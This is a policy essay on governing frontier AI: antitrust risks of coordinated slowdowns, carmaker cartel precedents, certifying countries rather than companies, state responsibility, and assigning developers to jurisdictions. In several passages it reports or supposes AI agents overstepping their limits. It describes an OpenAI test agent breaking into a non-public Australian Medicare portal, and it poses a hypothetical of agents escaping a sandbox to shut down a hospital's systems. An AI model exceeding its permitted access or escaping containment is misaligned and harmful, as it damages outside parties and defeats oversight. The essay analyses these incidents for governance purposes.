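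Common test standards are a little riskier. A standard that anyone may meet or exceed rarely harms competition, but the developers who write it could set it at a level a smaller rival would fail to meet, or agree not to exceed it. aicentral points out in *The "Safety" Cartel* that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over when a competitor's model clears it.

A joint outside evaluator is a risk because it could help laboratories coordinate by telling each how far the others have got. American courts are dealing with a similar question about pricing software. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an appeals court revived a lawsuit against Atlantic City casino hotels that had allegedly given private price and occupancy data to the same software provider. An evaluator that reported only whether each company had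 kept its own promises would be safer, but in an assurance game developers need to know whether their rivals have slowed down. Publishing the findings would help, since customers and regulators would learn them at the same time as competitors.

An agreed delay is legally much riskier because release dates are one of the main things developers compete on. A delay would be most likely to survive a legal challenge if it were short, tied to a specific flaw and over once the flaw was fixed. An agreed capability limit, such as the floor on perplexity implied by OpenAI's November proposal, is riskier still because it restricts product quality and may have no end date. Holland & Knight describes a milder version, in which a model that shows a dangerous ability must pass agreed safety tests before development continues. This is closer to a product standard, since a company whose model passes can continue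 developing it as fast as it likes.

OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and did not need a waiver to talk about it, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He is probably right that the companies can discuss safety without a waiver, but his point does not extend to an agreement to cap capability.

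### What happened to the carmakers

Carmakers have twice faced legal action for agreeing on the pace of a technology. In January 1969, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over pollution controls. The companies had agreed in the 1950s to share patents on the equipment. The government alleged that they had also agreed not to compete in developing it and to install it only on agreed dates. It further alleged that in 1964 they told California they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models, although they could have done so a year earlier. After California approved devices from independent suppliers, the carmakers found that they could meet the earlier date.

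The case was settled before trial through a consent decree, which a court approved in October 1969. The companies admitted no wrongdoing, but they accepted a ban on conspiring to hold back pollution controls and agreed to license their existing patents on the equipment free of charge. Because no court ruled on the allegations, the case shows what conduct the government was willing to challenge, but not whether a judge would have found it illegal.

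The European Commission's decision of July 2021 is a stronger precedent. Diesel cars can clean their exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. Between 2009 and 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group agreed on the size of their AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills, and assured one another that none would clean exhaust better than the law required. The Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen about €875 million in total. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the cartel. This was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on limits to technical development, rather than price fixing or market sharing, so the Commission reduced the fines. It did not object to the companies' other joint work, including a common filler neck for the tanks and quality standards for the fluid.

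An AI slowdown would resemble both cases in form, because rivals would be agreeing not to improve a product as fast as they could, but the differences favour the developers. The carmakers secretly held back equipment that protected the public, whereas the developers would openly hold back models they believed were dangerous. The carmakers' conduct is closer to an agreement among AI companies to do no more for safety than the law demands. According to Clubic, Roger Alford, a former deputy head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, warns that a collective agreement not to deploy safety measures could bring accusations of manipulating quality. Still, an agreement to limit capability would limit technical development, and the developers' better motive would matter mainly when they argued for an exemption.

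### Letters, exemptions and orders

The simplest protection is to ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a company's proposed plan. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. Both often take months, which is too slow when collaboration is urgent, according to Just Security. Private plaintiffs and state authorities can still sue, though courts may find agency guidance persuasive, according to Mondaq.

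Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, gives stronger protection. The government can invite companies to make a voluntary agreement that serves national defence. Officials supervise the meetings, and the attorney general must find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. Companies that act within the agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Using it to slow a technology would be very different and would need the support of an administration whose president has rejected a slowdown.

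Congress could also pass a specific antitrust exemption. On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would let companies share information about certain AI security risks, including weapons, loss of control and dangerous self-improvement. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the training, use or release of AI. They would first have to tell the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division which risk they were addressing and how far the restriction would go, but they would not need the division's approval. Google endorsed the bill in a press release from the Office of Senator Banks (2026).

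If someone sued, the companies would be protected only if they could prove that they had acted in good faith and that no substantial part of the agreement had another purpose. A developer that also hoped to save money on computing could struggle to prove that. The attorney general could still seek to stop a delay by showing that it was likely to increase AI security risks overall. Those risks include some AI development by hostile countries, so a government worried about China could argue that a delay would increase them. The bill would also keep the companies' notices secret, which makes it poorly suited to a slowdown that is supposed to earn public trust.

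A House version, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), is weaker than the Senate bill. It would protect the exchange of information to coordinate a delay but, unlike the Senate bill, does not expressly mention agreements to delay. The exemption would also end if the attorney general or the FTC determined that the companies were acting unreasonably, so a developer planning a six-month pause could not safely rely on being protected throughout.

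A government order avoids most of these problems. If Congress enacted the waiting period that Amodei proposed in November, each company would obey the law separately, without making an agreement with its rivals. In June, the American government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The draft bill that Anthropic showed to lawmakers in October would let a federal judge suspend a model at the Commerce Department's request, but only if the model posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. This emergency power would not set a pace for the industry.

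### The response since September

American officials have mostly been unwilling to grant an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an exemption together, The Indian Express reports. Two days later Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the administration was considering an update to the 2014 guidance. He offered to meet any frontier developer, but none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

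Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver for safety conversations. By 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had, at one stage earlier in the year, secured a narrow version in the annual defence policy bill.

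Most of the experts in the Chamber of Commerce's November survey opposed a special exemption, and the most common answer was that guidance from the authorities would be enough. Guidance probably would be enough for shared findings and test standards, but it cannot change the Supreme Court's decision about the engineers, and private plaintiffs have already gone to court. On 18 September, AI subscribers filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of an illegal agreement to slow down. According to Legal 500, the complaint relies on Amodei's call for coordinated pacing and other executives' public support for it. That is thin evidence of an agreement, particularly since the executives endorsed different things. The subscribers may also struggle to prove they lost anything. In a separate case, a judge recently dismissed consumers' claims against Google because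 they had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have been available.

The signatories of the White House Accord agreed to meet regularly and establish safety standards, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), but a president's approval does not exempt them from antitrust law. In 1940, the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge or tacit approval gave no immunity to oil companies that had propped up petrol prices.

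The EU's antitrust chief said in September that competition in AI reduces risk (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). Developers seeking an exemption under Article 101(3) would have to persuade the Commission of nearly the opposite. Europe also relies more on direct regulation. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, notes that much of what Amodei wanted became European law in August 2025. But the AI Act does not limit the pace of AI development, so a joint slowdown would still need to satisfy Article 101.

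### One exemption per jurisdiction

An American exemption would not protect a developer from European competition law. If OpenAI and Mistral agreed to delay their next models, the Schiff-Banks bill might protect them from a lawsuit in California, but the European Commission could still investigate the effect on European customers, and those customers could claim damages. Damages claims can far exceed a fine. In 2020 the Commission fined a group of ethylene buyers €260 million for coordinating their price negotiations. By mid-2026 sellers were reportedly claiming more than €10 billion, according to Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry*.

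A bloc that included Zhipu would need permission from a third government, since China's Anti-Monopoly Law also prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict the development of new technology. The Schiff-Banks bill would not cover a Chinese developer under state control, because it uses a definition, taken from a 2015 cybersecurity law, that excludes foreign governments and the entities they direct and control. The United States, the European Union and China would each have to allow the same delay over the same period, or order their own developers to observe it. If one government's permission ran out early, its developers would have to leave the agreement or risk breaking the law at home.

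## Why do many proposals bind countries rather than companies?

Many proposals for stronger international rules would have governments make the agreement and leave each government to deal with its own developers. This is because a government order avoids the competition-law problem and binds developers that never volunteered.

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) set out one of the most detailed proposals for binding countries. They propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries that regulate AI to an agreed standard, rather than certifying companies. They call this jurisdictional certification. The proposal excludes AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes. Two of the twelve authors worked at Microsoft, though they did not write on its behalf.

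### How a country would earn its certificate

The IAIO would first write minimum standards with national regulators and developers. In the version that Trager and colleagues sketch, countries would have to require three kinds of licence. Developers would need one for each model they trained with more than about 10^24 operations, and another for themselves if their total training passed a certain size. Data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips would need the third, and they could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers, so a developer trying to avoid the rules would have to find a data centre that was also willing to break them. The model threshold now looks low, at a hundredth of the one in the FRONTIER Act, but Trager and colleagues gave it only as an example, and they expected regulators to adjust it as training methods improved.

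The IAIO would then audit the country, checking that national law contained the standards and that the regulator could enforce them. The second check is harder, and Trager and colleagues borrow it from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering. The FATF judges countries on eleven practical outcomes as well as on their laws.

A country would want the certificate to protect its trade. Certified countries would refuse to import products whose supply chains contained AI from uncertified countries. A carmaker that used an uncertified country's model to design its engines could lose access to certified countries' markets, even if its cars contained no AI. Certified countries could also withhold inputs such as chips from uncertified ones.

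A stricter version would make these trade restrictions a condition of certification. Governments normally lose something by punishing another country, so each hopes that others will do it. Under the stricter version, a government that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk its own certificate, so enforcing the restrictions would be easier than ignoring them. But fewer governments may want to join on those terms, and Trager and colleagues concede that the arrangement could break down if one large market left.

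Suppose an audit finds that a country's regulator approves every application and inspects nobody. The IAIO withdraws the country's certificate, and every developer there loses foreign customers. This is unfair to the careful developers, but it gives them a strong reason to demand a better regulator.

Three bodies hold decision rights in this design. A national agency decides whether a developer may train or release a model, the IAIO decides whether to certify the country, and other governments decide whether to trade with it. Governments would not need to sign a treaty, because the IAIO could be a private non-profit like ICANN, which manages the internet's domain name system. Trager and colleagues leave that choice open, but they suggest reserving some board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear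 technology.

### Why not inspect the companies directly?

Many proposals bind countries rather than companies mainly to protect developers' secrets. An international inspector who examines a frontier model properly may learn how the developer trained it, and that knowledge could reach a rival government. Trager and colleagues write that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to discover technological secrets in this way. They propose leaving inspection to national agencies, which would act as a "firewall" between the developers and the international body.

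National agencies can also act faster. A domestic regulator can suspend a licence itself, whereas the IAEA refers violations to the UN Security Council, where rival powers argue about them. The plan is also easier to accept because each government could meet the standards in its own way.

The secrecy argument explains well what powerful states would agree to, but it gives less reason to expect effective oversight, because a firewall also stops the IAIO from seeing whether national inspectors are doing their work. Suppose a developer finds a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation. The licensing threshold should then fall to a tenth of its old level, but the developer's government may not want to tell the IAIO why, since the explanation would reveal the discovery. Trager and colleagues suggest that a government could recommend a new standard without giving its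 technical reasons. They accept that this might persuade other governments less, and a rival would probably be the hardest to persuade.

### Do audits and blacklists change what countries do?

Trager and colleagues modelled the IAIO on bodies that already audit countries in aviation, shipping and finance.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how its member states supervise their airlines and publishes the results. It cannot ground an airline, so national authorities enforce its standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses foreign regulators against those standards and can bar or restrict the airlines of a country that does not meet them. In May 2021 it downgraded Mexico, whose airlines could keep their existing US routes but not add new ones. Mexico amended its aviation law, and the FAA restored its rating in September 2023. Audits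 can also lead to help for the country audited. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its officials.

Mexico is only one country, and it depends unusually heavily on the American market. Trager and colleagues offer a global figure, but it is weak evidence that auditing made flying safer. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year ICAO was founded, to 23 in 2019, although the number of passengers had risen many thousandfold. Aircraft, engines and navigation all improved over those 75 years, and ICAO's compulsory audits began only in 1999.

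In shipping, the International Maritime Organization audits its member countries but cannot punish them. However, port authorities can detain or turn away ships from a country that fails to meet the organization's standards, so private companies bear the consequences of their government's failings, as they do in aviation.

The evidence is better for finance. The FATF publishes a "black" list of countries with serious weaknesses and a "grey" list of countries under closer monitoring. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with the FATF's forty recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. That figure combines listed and unlisted countries, so it doesn't isolate the effect of listing. The FATF's first blacklist, which named 23 countries and territories in 2000 and 2001, is a more direct test. By October 2006 the FATF had removed them all after each made reforms. However,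 the FATF itself judged when each had done enough, and nobody can know how many would have reformed anyway.

The lists work largely through banks. Julia Morse, a political scientist, concluded in 2019 that international banks had moved money away from listed countries, and that this pressure led more countries to make terrorist financing a crime. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that being grey-listed reduced the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP.

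Individual cases are harder to interpret. Monaco, which is on the FATF's grey list and wants to leave it, signed a new protocol on confiscating criminal assets on 14 October 2026, according to UA.News' *Monaco has signed the Council of Europe Protocol* (2026). Seven other European states signed on the same day, so Monaco might have signed without pressure from the FATF.

Trager and colleagues also cite a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues as evidence that treaties with a trade component are more likely to work. The review found that treaties about trade and finance usually achieved their aims, while treaties in most other fields, including shipping, did not. But an AI safety agreement that used trade penalties would not be a treaty about trade, so this finding does not show that the penalties would help. Hoffman's team did find that enforcement was the one design feature that might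 improve treaties in the other fields, which supports giving an AI agreement some means of enforcement, though not necessarily trade penalties.

Trade penalties would also be harder to apply to AI. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. Planes have to land and ships have to dock, but customers can reach a model over the internet, and anyone can copy its weights once the developer has published them. A customs officer inspecting a car cannot tell which model helped design it. The penalties would mainly affect large developers that sell openly, which for now include most frontier developers.

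### When does a country answer for a company?

Certification would give governments a new reason to supervise developers, but they already have others under international law. Suppose a developer's agents escape during a test and shut down a hospital's computers in another country.

Under the general rule, the developer's home state is not responsible for the attack itself. The UN's International Law Commission set out the rule in 2001, in articles that courts often treat as a statement of existing law. A state is responsible for its own officials, for people acting on its instructions or under its direction or control, and for conduct it later adopts as its own. A private developer running its own test normally fits none of these descriptions. The state would be responsible if its government had ordered the developer to attack the hospital.

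The state may still be responsible for failing to prevent the harm, because it has a duty of due diligence to take reasonable steps to stop private actors under its control from causing harm abroad. In the Trail Smelter case, fumes from a private company's smelter in Canada damaged land in Washington State. An arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible in 1941 and ordered controls on the smelter.

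Due diligence is a duty to make an effort, and a state can meet it even if harm occurs. A government would have a good defence if it had licensed the developer and inspected its sandbox, and a poor one if it had known of earlier escapes and done nothing. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, no government with a frontier developer can easily claim it did not know of the danger.

But nobody has settled which steps are reasonable for frontier AI, and governments disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace. In 2015, a UN group of government experts listed a version of the duty as a voluntary norm. An agreed standard for regulating AI would make the duty more useful, because a state that fell below the standard would struggle to argue that its supervision was reasonable.

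The rule for outer space is much stricter. In the 1960s, the Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for governments, while the United States wanted to let companies take part. The compromise, Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, lets companies operate in space but requires "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state, which bears international responsibility for their activities. On the usual reading, a state is responsible for its companies' conduct as if it were the state's own, even if the state supervised them carefully.

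Under a similar rule for AI, a developer would need its government's permission before training or running a frontier model, and officials would have to keep supervising the model while it was in use. If the agents shut down the hospital, the home state would be responsible as though a government agency had done it. A government facing such claims would want to inspect the sandbox first, and it would probably want the developer to cover the cost of any claims. American law already requires companies that launch rockets to insure against damage to others or prove that they can pay for it.

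Article VI does not specify how strict the supervision must be, and a company can evade supervision. In January 2018, the American startup Swarm Technologies launched four tiny satellites on an Indian rocket after the US communications regulator had refused permission because it feared they would be too hard to track. Swarm later paid a $900,000 penalty. An unlicensed training run would be harder to spot than a satellite, so a similar rule for AI would depend heavily on monitoring data centres.

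### Two agreements that work through governments

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, demands much less of companies. Article 3 requires each party to apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other private activity, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose, and declare how it will do so.

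Governments have already chosen different ways to cover private actors, according to the treaty record in the Dutch government's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them. Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures", a phrase that could cover almost any policy. The EU will use its AI Act, so developers selling there will mostly face rules they already had to follow.

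The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the convention "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemption of most private-sector activity to limit the convention's effectiveness. "Exemption" is slightly too strong, because a party must still do something about risks from private actors, but it could choose measures so weak that they would barely affect developers.

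The convention also has little to do with frontier models specifically. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that eight of its twenty jurisdictions negotiated or signed the convention, and that none of them took on a duty aimed at general-purpose models by doing so.

Even these modest duties were not yet in force in September 2026, two years after the signing ceremony. The convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, and the EU's does not count towards those three because it is not a member. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian news article, cites the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". It is binding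 in form, but governments have so far mainly used it to express support for a principle. Signatories must avoid acts that would defeat its purpose, but the American signature places no new duties on OpenAI or Anthropic.

Treaties can take less time than this. In 1944, 52 governments negotiated the convention that created ICAO in little more than a month, although it did not enter into force until 1947. Trager and colleagues thought governments could agree on the structure of their proposed AI organisation within six months of a summit. Agreement was easier in aviation, however, because the major powers all wanted international flights to be safe, whereas with AI one power may see another's delay as an opportunity.

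*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a much tougher agreement, called a conditional AI safety treaty. A developer could use more than a set amount of computation to train a model only under rigorous oversight. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's information security and its internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

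The power to pause makes this treaty very different from jurisdictional certification. Under jurisdictional certification, the IAIO could punish a country for poor regulation, but the national regulator would still decide each case. If the network of institutes decided collectively, foreign officials could stop a company that its own government wanted to continue. If each institute decided only for its own country, the treaty would be much closer to what Trager and colleagues proposed. Either way, the institutes would need new legal powers. The British institute, for example, tests models by agreement with developers and cannot order them to stop.

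The treaty's reach would depend on its threshold for training computation. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed international thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 to identify models with systemic risk, and a Biden administration order used 10^26 for reporting. Computation is useful for deciding which models to examine first because officials can measure it and larger training runs tend to produce more capable models. But officials can't tell from computation alone whether a particular model is dangerous, so the decision to pause would depend on the audits.

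Those audits will often be inconclusive. The British institute has said that current evaluations cannot give confident assurance that a system is safe, so much depends on who has the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues describe one researcher, Righetti, who wants tests that would clearly persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause. Two others, Miotti and Wasil, would make developers provide positive evidence of safety. Even if governments agreed on the rest of the treaty, development would continue under the first rule and stop under the second whenever the evidence was unclear.

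### Would a government restrain its own champion?

A government may be a poor judge of a company that brings it jobs, tax revenue and military advantages. In aviation, the model that Trager and colleagues rely on most, the FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety approval work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the plane one day after the second crash and the EU two days after, but the United States took three days.

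The FAA was one of the world's most experienced regulators, so money and skill are not enough to prevent the problem. But other governments did not need its permission to act. Importing countries could have similar power over AI. The European Commission already does, since it can restrict a model on the EU market even if the developer's home government objects. That protects customers in Europe but does not stop a dangerous training run in America.

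An international audit is supposed to detect favouritism, but the auditors may be reluctant to punish a powerful country. In 2016, an FATF evaluation found the United States non-compliant with its rule on identifying who really owns companies, yet the FATF has never put the United States on its grey list or its blacklist. In October 2022, it added Myanmar to the blacklist, which then contained only Iran and North Korea. Losing access to other markets seriously threatens a small economy, but is much less of a threat to a country whose own market everybody needs.

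The most serious weakness in jurisdictional certification is that the countries that matter most for frontier AI are the ones other countries would lose the most by excluding. Reserving board seats for them would make them more willing to join, but it would also make the board less likely to withdraw their certificates.

A shortage of inspectors is easier to deal with. Under the plan by Trager and colleagues, a country without enough experts could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, while its own government kept the power to punish them. Sharing inspectors would cost less than building an agency in every country, and would suit countries whose developers have few secrets that rivals want. In support, Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who remarked that a sign in a lift might be less credible if it said the building's owner had inspected the lift. His remark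 applies at least as well to the large countries, which would inspect their own developers under this plan.

Regulators would still depend on the developers. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that a few private organisations have most of the expertise needed to write standards. A regulator that relies on a company to explain its models may not notice what the company leaves out, and the European Commission has already learned of some incidents from the press. Hiring experts away from developers is expensive, and the national agency may have only one or two frontier developers to study. An international body could compare many more, and might notice that one developer reported far fewer incidents than its rivals, but it would need the kind of detailed information that the firewall is meant to keep from it.

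## Which country does a multinational developer belong to?

Jurisdictional certification works only if each developer has a home jurisdiction, the country that other governments treat as responsible for it. Many developers work in several countries. Google DeepMind has its head office in London and belongs to Alphabet, an American company, so Britain and the United States could each say the other should supervise it. An agreement that binds countries therefore needs a rule for assigning each developer to a country.

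Suppose a company incorporated in the United States trains a model in a data centre in the United Arab Emirates, employs its researchers in London and sells access to the model in the EU. Negotiators could assign the company to a country based on where it is incorporated, where it is headquartered and controlled, where the data centre is, where the chips come from, or where customers buy or use the model.

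### Five possible rules

Incorporation is the easiest test to apply, because anyone can look it up in a public register. It would make the example company American. International law already relies on it for some purposes. In the Barcelona Traction case of 1970, the International Court of Justice held that Belgium could not bring a claim on behalf of Belgian shareholders in a company incorporated in Canada. But a company's place of incorporation is a poor guide to where it does its work, and lawyers can set up a subsidiary abroad within weeks. If the company moved its next training run to a subsidiary in a country with no AI law, the rule would treat the subsidiary as foreign even though the same people ran it.

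A rule based on headquarters and control closes that gap. American export controls have used one since October 2023, requiring a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the company itself operates. The example company would probably still be American, though Britain could argue that the research leaders in London take the decisions that matter. Control is harder to prove than incorporation, since founders, investors and suppliers of computing power may each have a veto. A company can also move its headquarters. Manus, a maker of AI agents that began in China, moved to Singapore in 2025, but this did not end China's claim. When Meta agreed to buy Manus that December, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese export law.

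If the data centre's location decides the matter, the training run belongs to the UAE. Officials there can enter the building and cut off the power, which no other government can do without their help. Australian security agencies want frontier developers to train models in Australia for a similar reason. They think local training would give the government "access and influence" over leading systems, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

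However, a developer can copy the finished weights out of the country and then decide on release from anywhere. It could also split a training run between sites in different countries. In 2024 the startup Prime Intellect trained a model across three continents. That model was far smaller than a frontier model, and slow connections would make the method costly at a larger scale. A host country may also choose to give up its authority. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would let some data centres on its territory operate under a foreign country's law.

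A chip's origin depends on which stage of production counts. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. The United States claims authority over many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, so the data centre in the example would need its approval. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, or their equivalent, to the Emirati company G42, subject to security and reporting conditions.

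That power is strongest before the chips are delivered. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. A developer could also buy Chinese chips, or rent American ones in a third country. A chip rule makes more sense as leverage than as a way to assign developers to countries, because it would class a Chinese developer that trained on Nvidia chips as American.

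The last option, a market-access rule, gives authority to every government whose residents buy or use the model. In the example, that is the EU. A developer can escape the rule only by giving up customers, so it is the most expensive of the five to avoid. But it applies late, so the company could train a dangerous model and use it internally for months before selling anything.

### One training run, counted four times or not at all

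Four governments could therefore claim some authority over the example company. The United States could rely on incorporation, control and chips; the UAE on the data centre; Britain on the researchers; and the EU on sales. Taiwan might make a weaker claim based on having made the chips.

Suppose the run uses 10^26 operations. If all four governments count it, their totals add up to 4 × 10^26, and the run uses up part of each government's allowance. If each government also requires its own permission, any of them can stop the run. That would be cautious, but the governments could give conflicting orders. Britain might demand the weights for testing while the United States forbade their export.

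The training run could just as easily go uncounted. American officials could say that it took place abroad, and Emirati officials could say that the developer was foreign. Britain could say that it only hosted researchers, and the EU could say that nothing had reached its market. Each answer is reasonable, but together they would leave 10^26 operations out of every total. Governments already treat some greenhouse gas emissions similarly, reporting those from fuel for international shipping and aviation separately and leaving them out of national totals.

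Space law offers a way to avoid both errors. Several countries can take part in one launch, for example when one supplies the satellite and another the launch site. Under a 1975 convention, they must agree which of them will register the object. An earlier convention makes all of them liable for any damage it causes. An AI agreement could likewise require governments to name one country to count each training run, while the others keep authority over their own territory and markets. Control seems the best default for choosing that country, since it is harder to fake than incorporation and does not change whenever a developer rents a different data centre.

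### How the EU reaches foreign developers

The EU's AI Act is the most developed market-access rule for frontier AI. It applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, even if the company has no office there. The example company would have to appoint a representative in the EU, keep technical documentation and adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law. According to the Act's preamble, the copyright requirement applies even if the model was trained outside the EU.

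At 10^26 operations, the example run would also pass the Act's threshold for systemic risk. The company would then have to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. A market rule can therefore affect work in a Gulf data centre if the company eventually wants European customers. A separate provision covers AI systems whose output is used in the EU. It could apply to a Dubai firm that screened job applicants with AI for an employer in Paris, even if the firm sold no software in France.

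The Commission's enforcement powers cover foreign developers too. It can demand documents from them, require them to reduce risks and fine them for refusing access for an evaluation.

These powers depend on what the developer has to lose in Europe. The privacy regulators of Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, €20 million in 2022. After a Dutch fine of €30.5 million in 2024, Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could not claim to have no office or customers there. But a company can also withhold a single product from Europe. Meta's licence for the image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2 model, released in 2024, gave no rights to companies or individuals based in the EU.

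### An OpenAI agent on an Australian server

Australia had no comparable law when an OpenAI agent broke into one of its government websites in June 2026. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in the state of Victoria, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. The agent first failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance system, and opened public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

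News of the breach travelled slowly, according to documents tabled in parliament and described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. About four weeks later, on 10 September, the company emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, keeps for security tips from the public. Agency staff noticed the message about 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach only on 19 September, nine days after OpenAI's email.

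In early September, between the discovery and the email, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles travelled to California to meet Altman and other executives about working together on AI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in New York on 23 September. He told reporters that he had met Altman and complained that the company "took way too long" to inform his government, according to The National's *OpenAI ‘will face legal consequences’ after hack, Australia’s PM says* (2026).

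OpenAI appeared before an Australian parliamentary committee on 6 October. Sam Altman declined to attend and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, who flew in from the United States and apologised, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). A committee has little power to compel a witness who stays abroad. In 2018, Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg refused to appear before a committee in London with members from nine parliaments, and the company sent a more junior executive.

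OpenAI had business reasons to cooperate. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the committee in writing that Australia would need to change its copyright law to encourage local data centres and training. This gave the government some influence over OpenAI, but it also wanted the companies' investment, which gave it a reason not to press too hard.

Dealing directly with the company produced results. OpenAI promised to notify victims immediately, even with partial information, and it told the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. It also supported mandatory reporting. But OpenAI chose when to tell Australia, whom to tell and which executive to send. The agency's security chief planned to ask the company not to publicise the breach without mutual agreement. OpenAI says it has notified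 more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. A country with a smaller market could not count on a visit from Kwon.

Information Age's account of the nine days after the email mentions no American official. If an agreement had made the United States answerable for OpenAI, Australia could have complained to Washington. The complaint might have achieved little, since President Trump told the UN General Assembly that week that fears about AI were part of a hoax.

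Australia has since chosen a market-access rule. On 10 November, Albanese announced a regulator to enforce standards on all frontier companies that want to operate in the country, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*. Companies would have to maintain security controls throughout a model's development and report incidents quickly. The rule would cover OpenAI, but an agent can enter an Australian server over the internet even if its developer has no Australian customers.

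Australia's best claim over such a developer would be that the harm happened on its territory, a basis that none of the five rules includes. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that a government review proposed a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. If parliament wrote the offence to cover harm caused from abroad, the offence could apply to a developer that the market rule missed. Australia would probably still need help from the developer's home country to enforce it.

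### Would developers move, as shipowners did?

If some countries regulate developers strictly, others may attract them with weak rules. Chesterman expects companies to seek permissive jurisdictions. Shipping is the best-known precedent. A ship has the nationality of the country whose flag it flies, and that country is responsible for supervising its safety and crew. Many owners register their ships in a country with low taxes and light rules, a practice known as using a "flag of convenience".

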